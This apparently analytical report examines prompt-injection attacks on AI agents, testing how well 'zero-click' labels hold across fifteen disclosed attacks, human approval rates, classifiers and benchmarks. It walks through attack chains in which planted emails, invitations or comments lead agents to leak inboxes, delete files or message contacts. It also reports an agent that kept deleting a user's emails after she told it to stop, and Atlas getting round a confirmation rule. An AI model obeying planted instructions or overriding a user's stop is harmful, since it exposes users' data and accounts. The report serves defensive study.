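The evidence on this is indirect. Wu and colleagues' 90.48% measures freedom to act, and their sample consists of applications with public code, not weighted by number of users. Daelman reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had repository automation with the vulnerable pattern, but adds that researchers have confirmed a working attack for only some of these workflows and that only collaborators can trigger some of them.

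Companies that sell such agents want them to be widely used. Microsoft presented McKinsey's agent as an example of what customers could build, and CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will solve 80% of customer problems by 2029. That forecast doesn't measure how many agents today start working when a stranger sends a message, or how many of those have access to anything valuable.

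### What limits these attacks instead of the victim

When an agent starts without anyone asking, an attack depends on the operator's earlier choices about who can trigger the agent and what it can do once triggered.

| Agent | Trigger | Who could start it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's copy of McKinsey's agent | New email | Anyone who knew the address | Read customer records and email anyone |
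| Triage agent for Gemini CLI | New issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Edit public issues, with secret keys within reach |
| Triage agent for Cline | New issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands and write files that the release process might reuse |

Zenity advises operators to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This suits an agent that serves known colleagues, but not a customer-service inbox or an open-source project's bug tracker, since both are meant to take messages from strangers. Even with a list, an attacker who had broken into a listed customer's mailbox could still email the agent from it.

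In its research, Zenity argues that agents are unsafe even if their builders do everything right. In a later piece promoting its own protection for Copilot Studio, however, it calls the agent in its demonstration "misconfigured" because untrusted people could reach it and it had privileged permissions. Both accounts can be true if the configuration that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous, as it does for an agent that has to answer strangers.

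Limiting what the agent can do is often easier. Zenity's agent only needed to email the firm's own account representatives. If its email tool had refused outside addresses, the attacker could still have started the agent but would have needed another way to get the records out. Daelman similarly recommends removing an agent's ability to write to issues. Wu and colleagues found that Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tools according to its task, reduced the success rate of their attack from 73.54% to 26.67%. Instructions telling the model to be wary of planted text left the rate above 70%. Their own defence, which checks with the mail service whether the claimed fault exists and whether the action fits the user's task, stopped all 480 attempts, though they designed it against this particular attack.

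CVSS scores don't reflect these conditions, because FIRST tells scorers to assume whatever configuration an attack needs. A flaw that affects one careless project in a thousand can get the same score as one that affects every customer. But an attacker can look for the deployments where a stranger's message starts the agent. Public projects on GitHub generally publish their automation files, so he can read the settings before he opens an issue. He can also email a company to find out whether an agent is behind its inbox.

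Default settings determine how exposed an agent is to strangers when the operator never changes them. Strangers could not start the Claude Code action by default, but a project could let them by changing one setting. Suppliers can also tighten a default after an attack. Claw Times (2026), relaying a VentureBeat report, describes flaws that Capsule Security found in Copilot Studio and in Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft's patch for the Copilot Studio flaw, which involved form submissions, did not fully stop data from leaking. Salesforce fixed the reported case and made human confirmation the default for actions its agents take by email. A stranger's message may still start the agent under that default, but an employee must approve such actions.

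## Attacks that need the victim to approve an action

An approval request lets the user stop an agent that has already read the planted text and followed it. How well this protects the user depends on which actions require approval, what the request shows, and whether the user reads it.

### Where products ask, and where they don't

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely at launch but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Text planted in a project could therefore reach the model without the developer approving anything. The developer was asked only if the agent then tried to take one of those actions.

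Claude Code's approval request shows the proposed command, and the developer accepts or refuses it. Anthropic considers this workable because most Claude Code users can read shell commands. It does not expect office workers to judge such commands, so Cowork, its agent for general office work, instead runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user chooses and any accounts they connect.

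Many developers had already reduced the number of permission requests they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a request.

On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a second model, a classifier, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks shell commands, web fetches and external tools, but not file reads, file searches or edits to files inside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent asks the developer instead. On 22 October Anthropic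 announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too.

For agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends that developers set an explicit rule for payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outgoing messages. Wu and colleagues tested 63 email applications, and only six required confirmation for sensitive operations.

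The controller has to hold an action back until the person answers, because an agent told to ask first may act anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

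The wording of the request also matters. If Marta's assistant asks only whether it may reply to a supplier, she cannot know that the reply contains the firm's bank details.

### How often people accept

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from its post on building auto mode, published around March 2026, which states that "in practice users accept 93% of them anyway". The August post gives a rate of 97%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the increase may not mean that users became less careful.

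Both figures cover all permission requests, most of which are for harmless commands that a careful developer would also accept. Suppose one request in a thousand came from a hijacked agent. A developer who refused every one of these, and 2.9% of the rest, would still accept 97% of requests overall. The figures therefore don't measure how developers would respond to an attack.

Anthropic also ran a study that comes closer to answering this. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest would have let it run.

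The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have approved the planted command more readily than people with something to lose. The command was also clearly dangerous, and testers might have approved more often if it had been made to look ordinary, as an attacker would try to do. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Yan found a much lower acceptance rate among people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action accepted these seven 40.3% of the time. Only 20.6% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm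 a flight.

The study involved no attacker, and the unrequested actions were mostly plausible favours. Still, it suggests that people can refuse many unrequested actions when the request describes the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Of the actions the task required, 94.1% went through, so participants were not simply refusing everything. Claude Code's users also look harder at some requests than at others. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions.

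#### Whether fewer requests would help

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears down the attention that supervision needs. Anthropic calls this effect approval fatigue and found some evidence of it in a study. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

But about 83% of testers accepted a dangerous command before they had much reason to be tired. Fatigue can explain only the remaining 12 points or so, and perhaps not all of those, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

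Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of approval requests doesn't by itself make people more careful. In one version of the assistant, a model handled the safest actions and left only ten of the 18 to participants, including all seven that they hadn't requested. Participants accepted those unrequested actions 46.1% of the time, slightly more often than when they had to decide on all 18.

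In another version, participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they accepted 66.8% of the unrequested actions. This comparison is weaker because only participants who had chosen "ask" saw these requests.

### Whether people notice that an agent is hijacked

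A person who suspects her agent is more likely to refuse its requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become suspicious in *Are You Sure?*. They gave 303 participants everyday tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and attacked the agent during each task. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

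Of those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure, and 2.7% correctly described the attack. The question implied that something was wrong, so fewer would probably have reported a problem without being asked.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. In another table, they report that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack. Each person did three tasks, so both numbers could be right if most of the 85 noticed only one attack. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw different warnings, which makes comparisons between the groups less certain.

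When the agent's output looked suspicious, an alert interrupted participants and required them to acknowledge it. This raised the share who noticed the attack to 25%. The alert helped most where the output was easy to check. In a web search task, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, where the hijacked agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Marta's situation is like the email task, because she would have to read her assistant's email and compare it with what she had asked for to tell whether it is legitimate.

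Participants with advanced IT or coding experience noticed attacks slightly less often than the others under every kind of warning. Li and colleagues think experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the process behind it.

Two studies without attackers had mixed results on how well people supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left hidden defects in its work. They were often highly confident when they missed a defect, and some misread visible evidence of one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, helped people avoid manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

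None of these three studies measured whether people would approve a hijacked agent's request, though someone who notices nothing wrong has little reason to refuse.

### Who is responsible for an approved action

A vendor may decide that a reported attack is not a flaw in its product because the victim approved something first. Anthropic's refusal of Adversa AI's report, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented case.

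Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) describes an attack on a developer who downloads a stranger's project and opens it in Claude Code. The agent asks whether she trusts the folder. If she says yes, it can start programs that the project defines, with her full access to the machine. The attack doesn't require a model to read or obey planted text, so it is not prompt injection, but it raises the same question about consent.

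If code runs before the developer has answered the trust prompt, Anthropic's security team treats that as a vulnerability, and it has fixed such flaws. It considers anything that runs afterwards to be covered by the developer's consent.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the developer's consent is uninformed. The prompt asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust" and mentions files "here", but a program that starts after she accepts can also read files elsewhere on her computer. An earlier version of the prompt warned that the project could run code and offered to continue with those programs switched off, but version 2.1 removed both.

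Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with refusal as the default answer, for a setting it considers less dangerous. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

Adversa AI then compared the trust prompts of four command-line coding agents. All of them start the project's programs once the developer accepts.

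| Coding agent | Warns about the project's programs | Lists them | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI did not go through the usual disclosure process with the other three vendors because it considered the behaviour a shared convention rather than one company's bug. It therefore has no response from them to compare with Anthropic's.

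In VentureBeat's reading, Anthropic's responses to several reports show that the company treats the user's decision to trust something as its security boundary. Two of these reports came from the security companies Mitiga and OX Security. Anthropic ruled Mitiga's out of scope and called the behaviour in OX Security's "expected".

Anthropic's position is defensible as a rule about responsibility. Developers have always been able to download a stranger's code and run it, and a vendor can't protect someone who insists on doing so. But the rule depends on users making a decision when they accept a prompt, and Anthropic itself writes that many users seem to click through Claude Code's permission requests reflexively. It has not published an acceptance rate for the trust prompt, which appears far less often and may get more attention.

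An attack ruled out of scope may still work often. A security team that reads "requires user approval" in a disclosure needs to know how many of its own staff would approve the action.

### Whether a step that nearly everyone accepts is a barrier

Let *s* be the chance that an attack would succeed if the agent never had to ask. If the victim accepts each request with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the attack needs *k* requests, it succeeds with probability

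s × aᵏ

If *s* is 50% and the victim accepts 90% of requests, the chance of success is 45% with one request, 40.5% with two, 36.5% with three and 29.5% with five. The table shows what share of *s* remains at several acceptance rates.

| Chance of accepting each request | 1 request | 2 requests | 3 requests | 5 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests) | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
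| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 86.4% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 86% | 75% | 64% | 48% |
| 40.3% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | 40% | 16% | 7% | 1% |

The columns for several requests probably make approval look more protective than it is, because one person's answers are not independent. Someone who has let the agent open the finance folder is likely to let it send the email too. In the extreme case, if nine people in ten accept every request and the tenth refuses every request, five requests stop no more attacks than one.

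A refusal may not end the attack, because the agent can ask again or try another way. If each of Yan's participants had a 40.3% chance of accepting on every attempt, 64% would have accepted by the second and 79% by the third. Repeated requests might make people suspicious, so these figures are upper estimates.

But refusals can expose an attack on many people. If an attacker targets 50 employees and each has a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.5%. This helps the firm only if the person who refuses realises something is wrong and reports it. Few of Li and colleagues' participants recognised an attack, and a developer who rejects an odd command may think the agent made a mistake.

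Approval requests are a barrier, but their strength varies too much for a yes-or-no label. Although an attack that needs one approval is not zero-click, the request would stop only about one in seven otherwise successful attacks if victims behaved like Anthropic's testers. Yan's plainly worded requests stopped about three in five unrequested actions. CVSS would give both kinds of request the same value for user interaction.

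Auto mode, in which a classifier approves an agent's actions instead of a person, may raise an attack's CVSS score while making the attack far less likely to work. If a stranger's message starts an agent by itself but a person must approve the agent's actions, an attack on it would count as requiring user interaction. If a classifier approves them instead, the same attack requires no user interaction. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while people let through 86.4%.

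The classifier's advantage may be smaller in practice. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection directly, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the models themselves stopped nearly all the attacks in that test. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what an automated reviewer can add. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

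Human approval and classifiers help little if the attacker gets the user to give the instructions herself. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task but included a step that sent login details to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's classifier judges actions by what the user asked for, and here the user had unknowingly asked for the theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped it.

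## How often zero-click labels hold up

Fifteen attacks published between June 2025 and August 2026 allow a rough test of the label. For each attack, the discloser's title or text uses "zero-click", "0click", "no user interaction" or a near equivalent, such as "no clicks" or "no user action". An announcement that covers several products counts once for each product whose attack is documented well enough to score. For example, Zenity Labs (2025) announced AgentFlayer as "0click" compromises of ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and Cursor, which counts as four attacks.

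An attack passes the strict test if it works without anyone acting. It passes the ordinary-use test if the victim does nothing that an assistant's owner would hesitate to do. It passes the exit test if the data can leave without a click.

### Link previews in chat apps

Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch the page behind any link in a message to show a preview. Willison (2024) passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that planted text could exploit this by getting an assistant to post a link with private data in its address. The app's request for the preview then delivers the data to whoever runs the server.

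In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, leaks data through previews in its default Telegram set-up. Owners can prevent this by switching previews off.

PromptArmor writes that the preview request happens "without requiring any user interaction", which is true of the preview. But the same page says that users expose themselves by querying an agent through a chat app, and that the data can leave as soon as the agent responds. Like the image in EchoLeak that loaded by itself, the preview removes the need to click a link. The user still has to ask the agent something, and PromptArmor doesn't say what she has to ask for the agent to come across the planted text. PromptArmor also invited the public to test their own agents, and displayed the riskiest combinations of agent and app that people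 reported.

### A request to complete the tasks in an inbox

*From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a "Zero-Click Google Drive Wiper" that the security company Straiker tried on Perplexity's Comet browser. The victim has connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive, and asks it to check her email "and complete all my recent organization tasks". One of the emails, apparently from a colleague, politely asks her to tidy the Drive and delete loose files. Comet does so without checking with her first. The files go to Drive's trash, where an owner can normally restore them.

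Rousseau acknowledges that the attack takes one request from the user, and uses "zero-click" to mean that the victim doesn't have to fall for a phishing link. But the request is broad. Marta might ask every day which emails need an answer without ever telling an assistant to do whatever the emails say. Comet's user did tell it to carry out tasks from her inbox, and deleting loose files is such a task, so even a model that never confused an email with its user's orders might have deleted them.

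### Zenity's attacks on Claude and ChatGPT Atlas

In August 2026 Zenity presented attacks on five browsers with AI agents under the name PleaseFix. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* advertises them as "0Click" exploits with "zero human intervention". Zenity's detailed accounts of two of the attacks describe what the victim has to do.

In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the attacker emails the victim an invitation to coffee containing hidden instructions. Nothing happens until she asks Claude's Chrome extension to "summarize my last emails". Claude then runs the attacker's code in her logged-in browser, and the code sends her inbox to the attacker. She also gets the summary she asked for, so she has no reason to suspect anything. Zenity's researchers used the same access to collect sign-in codes from the inbox and take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. They write that the Slack takeover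 happened "without a single click by the unsuspecting user".

That claim doesn't cover everything in the post. The researchers also shared all the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker, which required the victim to approve a plan that Claude proposed. Zenity says the plan looked reasonable, but a victim who had asked only for an email summary might wonder why it mentioned Drive.

Zenity reported the attacks in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's programme closed the first report as "Informative", and Anthropic ruled the second ineligible. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that neither these flaws nor those in Atlas had a patch.

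Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The attacker plants a comment under a popular post on X and waits for a reader to ask Atlas something like "sign me up for the newsletter from this tweet". The comment leads Atlas to the attacker's site, which gets it to send phishing messages to all the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In a second attack, Atlas fills the victim's Amazon basket and changes the delivery address. OpenAI's code stops Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asks Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

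Atlas is also supposed to ask the user before sending a message for her. But this rule is only an instruction to the model, and the planted text got around it by claiming she had already confirmed.

Zenity calls both Atlas attacks "0-click" and says they start from "completely benign user requests". The victim has to be signed in to WhatsApp or Amazon, come across a thread containing the attacker's comment, and ask Atlas to act on something in the thread. Atlas then has to follow the instructions in the comment. The attacker can improve the odds by choosing popular threads, but Zenity doesn't estimate how many readers would make such a request.

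In March, Zenity (2026) announced an attack on Comet as "zero-click agent hijacking", but the attack begins when the user asks Comet to accept the attacker's calendar invitation. Another attack listed on the overview page plants false entries in the browser's history with "a single click, by the user or the agent". In the abstract of a talk, Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, promises "zero-click attack chains", but writes in the next sentence that user "interaction with social media" sets off some of them.

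### Fifteen labels against three tests

In the table, "unclear" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter, and "n/a" marks attacks that were not after data.

| Attack | Published | Discloser's label | What the demonstration required of the victim | Strict | Ordinary use | Exit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | "Zero-Click" | Asks a question on an office topic | No | Yes | Yes |
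| AgentFlayer, ChatGPT Connectors | August 2025 | "0click" | Uploads the attacker's file and asks for a summary | No | Unclear | Yes |
| AgentFlayer, Cursor with Jira | August 2025 | "0click" | Asks for help with the attacker's ticket, with auto-run on | No | Yes | Yes |
| AgentFlayer, Salesforce Einstein | August 2025 | "0click" | Asks for the latest support cases | No | Yes | Yes |
| AgentFlayer, Copilot Studio | August 2025 | "0click" | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
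| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | September 2025 | "no user action" | Asks for research on the day's email | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drive wiper, Comet | December 2025 | "Zero-Click" | Asks Comet to complete the tasks in her email | No | Unclear | n/a |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | December 2025 | "No clicks" | Searches for the attacker's subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT with Gmail | January 2026 | No user action "beyond normal conversation" | Makes a request about Gmail | No | Yes | Yes |
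| Link previews, OpenClaw and others | February 2026 | No "user interaction" | Messages the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| PleaseFix, Comet | March 2026 | "zero-click" | Asks Comet to accept the attacker's invitation | No | Unclear | Yes |
| ShadowPrompt, Claude extension | March 2026 | "No clicks" | Opens the attacker's page | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Gmail hook, OpenClaw | By June 2026 | "0-Click" | Probably nothing | Unclear | Unclear | n/a |
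| PleaseFix, Claude in Chrome | August 2026 | "without a single click" | Asks for a summary of recent email | No | Yes | Yes |
| PleaseFix, ChatGPT Atlas | August 2026 | "0-click" | Asks Atlas to act on a thread on X | No | Yes | n/a |
| **Label holds** | | | | **1 of 15** | **10 of 15** | **12 of 12** |

Only the attack on Zenity's copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent clearly passes the strict test, as it started whenever an email arrived. The attack on OpenClaw's Gmail hook may also pass. A hook is software that runs when some event occurs, so this one probably starts the agent when new mail arrives. In *BrokenClaw Part 7*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) lists this attack as the first part of the series, with "0-Click" in the title. In the seventh part, OpenClaw runs an attacker's code when someone asks it to summarise an email, and the title does not include "0-Click".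 This suggests that veganmosfet uses the term in something like its original sense, but two titles are limited evidence.

No attack clearly fails the ordinary-use test, but five are unclear. In three of those, the victim uploads a stranger's file, accepts a stranger's invitation or opens the attacker's page. Each of these actions can be routine or careless, depending on who seems to have sent the item and why the victim trusts it. In Straiker's attack, the victim delegates more than many users would. The Gmail hook is unclear only because its trigger is unclear. A stricter scorer could also mark the Cursor attack as unclear because the developer had turned off permission requests, which would leave nine of the 15 attacks clearly passing.

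All 12 attacks that aimed to steal data got it out without a click. The attacks on Comet's Drive and on Atlas had other aims, but they also did their damage without a click. This fits the history of EchoLeak, where Ravia's group worked to remove the click from the last step. Getting data out without a click isn't enough for the zero-click label, though. In SearchLeak and AgentForger, the data also left without a further click, but Varonis and Zenity called them one-click attacks because the victim had to follow a link at the start.

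Disclosers therefore seem to call an exploit "zero-click" when the victim doesn't click a link from the attacker, regardless of what she types, uploads or asks for. ShadowPrompt doesn't clearly fit even this definition, since the victim may reach the attacker's page through a link.

Nine of the 15 attacks work only after the victim makes an ordinary request or asks an ordinary question. Three need her to give the attacker's item to the agent, and one needs her to open a page. The other two involve the Copilot Studio agent and the Gmail hook. Only one of the 15, or perhaps two, would count as zero-click in the sense used for phones, where the victim does nothing.

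#### How far to trust the counts

The sample is small and not random. It consists of 15 attacks that drew enough attention for their details to be easy to find, and seven of them are Zenity's. Of the other eight, none clearly passes the strict test and five clearly pass the ordinary-use test. All six of those counted for the exit test clearly pass it. The pattern is therefore not limited to Zenity's attacks, although the only clear pass on the strict test is one of them.

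Choosing attacks by their label also leaves out unlabeled attacks that would pass the strict test, such as those on the agents that triaged every new GitHub issue. The 1 in 15 is therefore the share of labeled attacks that pass the strict test, not the share of all attacks that need nobody to act.

Two recent attacks are missing because the claims about what the victim must do come from press reports. One is SalesBleed, where it is unclear whether an employee has to start the agent. The other is an attack by the security company Salt Labs on Manus, Meta's general-purpose agent. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus flagged as malicious in its response. The researchers then disguised the instruction as encoded content. Manus decoded it, ran the code, and warned its owner only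 afterwards. Salt Labs says the flaw has since been fixed.

The mention of a response suggests that someone had asked Manus to look at the email, but TechRadar does not say what the testers typed. Infobae's *Basta un correo electrónico para engañar a un agente de IA* ("One email is enough to fool an AI agent", 2026) gives only a general example in which a person asks for a summary. The attack could also have started without a request, because Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* lists automation triggered by email among the ways to give Manus work. If SalesBleed and the Manus attack had both qualified and started by themselves, the strict count would be three of 17, or four with the Gmail hook.

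The agent also needs access to the account, whoever starts it. TechRadar quotes a report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers and 27% to calendars. The quotation doesn't make clear whether the figures include consumers who use no agent, and people who have given access may not use it often.

### How another list compares

Few people seem to have counted what the victim does across published attacks. The closest thing to such a count is Adversa AI's list of ten zero-click attacks, which it introduces as cases where the victim "clicked nothing, approved nothing". The same strict test can be applied to the list's descriptions of the triggers.

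Seven of the ten depend on a user giving the agent a task: EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, GeminiJack, ZombieAgent, PleaseFix, the Copilot attack from Black Hat in 2024, and DuneSlide. In DuneSlide, a pair of flaws in Cursor, the agent picks up planted text from a web search or a connected server while working for a developer.

TrustFall comes in two versions. One requires the developer to accept the folder prompt, and Adversa AI calls this version one-click, although its introduction suggests otherwise. The other runs in an automated build and requires no human action.

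It is unclear from the list who starts the agent in the last two cases. In ShareLeak, a stranger's entry in a public form reaches an agent built with Copilot Studio. Morris II, a research project from 2024, is a worm that spreads between email assistants. So one of the ten attacks passes the strict test in at least one version, and at most three do. This is close to the 1 in 15 above, but the two counts are not independent, because five of Adversa AI's ten entries also appear in the table.

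Adversa AI says the August work on PleaseFix made the attacks "properly zero-click", because a routine request to summarise the inbox was now enough. In the original attack on Comet, the user asked the agent to accept the attacker's meeting. Adversa AI's own definition doesn't require this distinction, since accepting a meeting is also part of a normal workflow. In practice, though, Adversa AI seems to agree with Ravia that asking a general question differs from pointing the agent at the attacker's item.

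### Conditions that press reports dropped

The label becomes less accurate when other writers repeat it without its conditions. The Hacker News (2025) called Straiker's attack zero-click but quoted the request that the user has to make. SC Media's *Novel Comet-targeted attack wipes Google Drive*, a short item based on that article, says that attackers could write polite emails that make Comet delete files "without confirmation from the user". It leaves out the user's request to complete the tasks in the inbox. A reader would conclude that anyone who has connected Comet to Gmail and Drive could lose files just by receiving an email.

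Descriptions of PromptArmor's work on link previews changed in a similar way. PromptArmor had said that the preview needs no user interaction. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* calls the whole exploit a "zero-click prompt injection attack", a label that doesn't appear on PromptArmor's page. The software company SoftwareSeni writes that the attack needs no user interaction "beyond having an AI agent deployed in a messaging channel", which leaves out the user who queries the agent. SoftwareSeni's version could be true of a bot that answers every message in a channel, including the attacker's, but PromptArmor describes an agent that responds to its user.

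Other errors add a condition or a consequence. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* quotes Zenity's statement that the victim has to upload a file to ChatGPT, but its list of affected products attributes the compromise to an "email-triggered prompt injection". Taken literally, that description would pass the strict test, but Zenity's demonstration does not. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary of the PleaseFix research that says the flaws were "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The entry's explanation, however, calls the attack a proof of concept.

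Even a short account of an attack has room to state what the victim must do. VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* calls the attack zero-click, with "one important caveat", and advises readers to be careful when they ask an AI browser to handle meeting invitations. PromptArmor stated the condition in half a sentence, "When asked to summarize the user's recent mail", at the start of its description of an attack on the email program Superhuman, whose AI assistant sent the contents of dozens of private emails to an attacker's online form.

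## What evaluations assume about whether the agent reads the planted text

A disclosure such as ShadowLeak shows that an attack can work on one product with one wording. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models or test defences. These are fixed sets of test cases that can be run on any model. Most benchmarks deliberately leave out what the victim would have to do, which press reports also often overlook. Researchers put the planted text where the agent will come across it during its task, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never have encountered it.

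### How a benchmark run works

A run needs a user task, a place for the planted text, an attacker's goal and a way to check whether the agent carried out that goal. Suppose researchers modelled a run on Marta's firm. The user's task might be to list the suppliers who have changed their delivery terms, and the attacker's goal might be to make the agent send the firm's bank details to an outside address. The researchers fill a simulated mailbox with harmless emails and leave a gap in one of them, where a program inserts the attacker's instructions. They give the agent the task and let it use its tools until it finishes. A program then checks the simulated outbox and counts the attack as successful if the bank details went to the outside address.

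Researchers repeat this with many pairs of tasks and goals, and report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal ÷ all runs

If the agent reads the planted text in every run, this is a conditional success rate. An attacker who emails a real firm also depends on the reading rate:

end-to-end success rate = reading rate × conditional success rate

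A benchmark figure of 40% would therefore mean 4% for an attacker whose email Marta's assistant reads one time in ten.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks a health app for good reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment.

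The agent in this test never looks up the reviews itself. The researchers assume it has already made the right call to the app, give it the poisoned reply, and judge what it does next. They also edited the replies by hand to match the requests, so a user who asks for notes about budgets gets notes about budgets. The attacker in GeminiJack had no guarantee that a search would return his budget document.

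An agent running on GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a standard sentence urging the model to comply. Data-stealing attacks took two steps. Without the added sentence, GPT-4 fetched the user's data in 32.7% of cases, and once it had the data it sent them on 97.7% of the time, so almost all the attacks that failed did so at the first step. These percentages exclude runs in which the model produced unusable output, so they are conditional on usable output as well as on the agent reading the planted text.

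In the benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, the agent has to find the text itself. It works in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank, and chooses which tools to call. The planted text reaches it only when a call returns the item that contains it. Each of the 97 user tasks meets every attacker goal in the same environment:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

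*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a more recent count of over 900.

The agent encounters the planted text because of where the researchers put it. Every user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the researchers use this list to put the text in places "actually queried by the model". For example, one task asks for the number of appointments the user has on 15 May and a summary of their descriptions. An agent solving this task would read an instruction planted in the description of one of that day's appointments.

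Even so, AgentDojo doesn't guarantee that the agent reads the planted text. When the benchmark appeared, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and an agent that gave up before opening the poisoned item would have counted as resisting the attack. The reported attack success rates are therefore slightly lower than the rates for agents that read the text, though the gap should be small for models that rarely fail the tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a check for a related problem, that the agent may be unable to carry out the attacker's goal at all. Researchers can give the agent that goal as an ordinary user request, and if it fails even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

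The position of the planted text in a tool's reply also matters. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in up to 70% of cases when the text came near the end, compared with 47.7% overall for the best version of the main attack. The rate was 92% in the Slack environment, perhaps because attackers there controlled a large share of what the tools returned. A stranger's email among 30 others in Marta's mailbox would make up a much smaller share, so a real attacker might succeed less often than in the benchmark, even after the assistant has read his email.

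### WASP and the difference between starting and finishing

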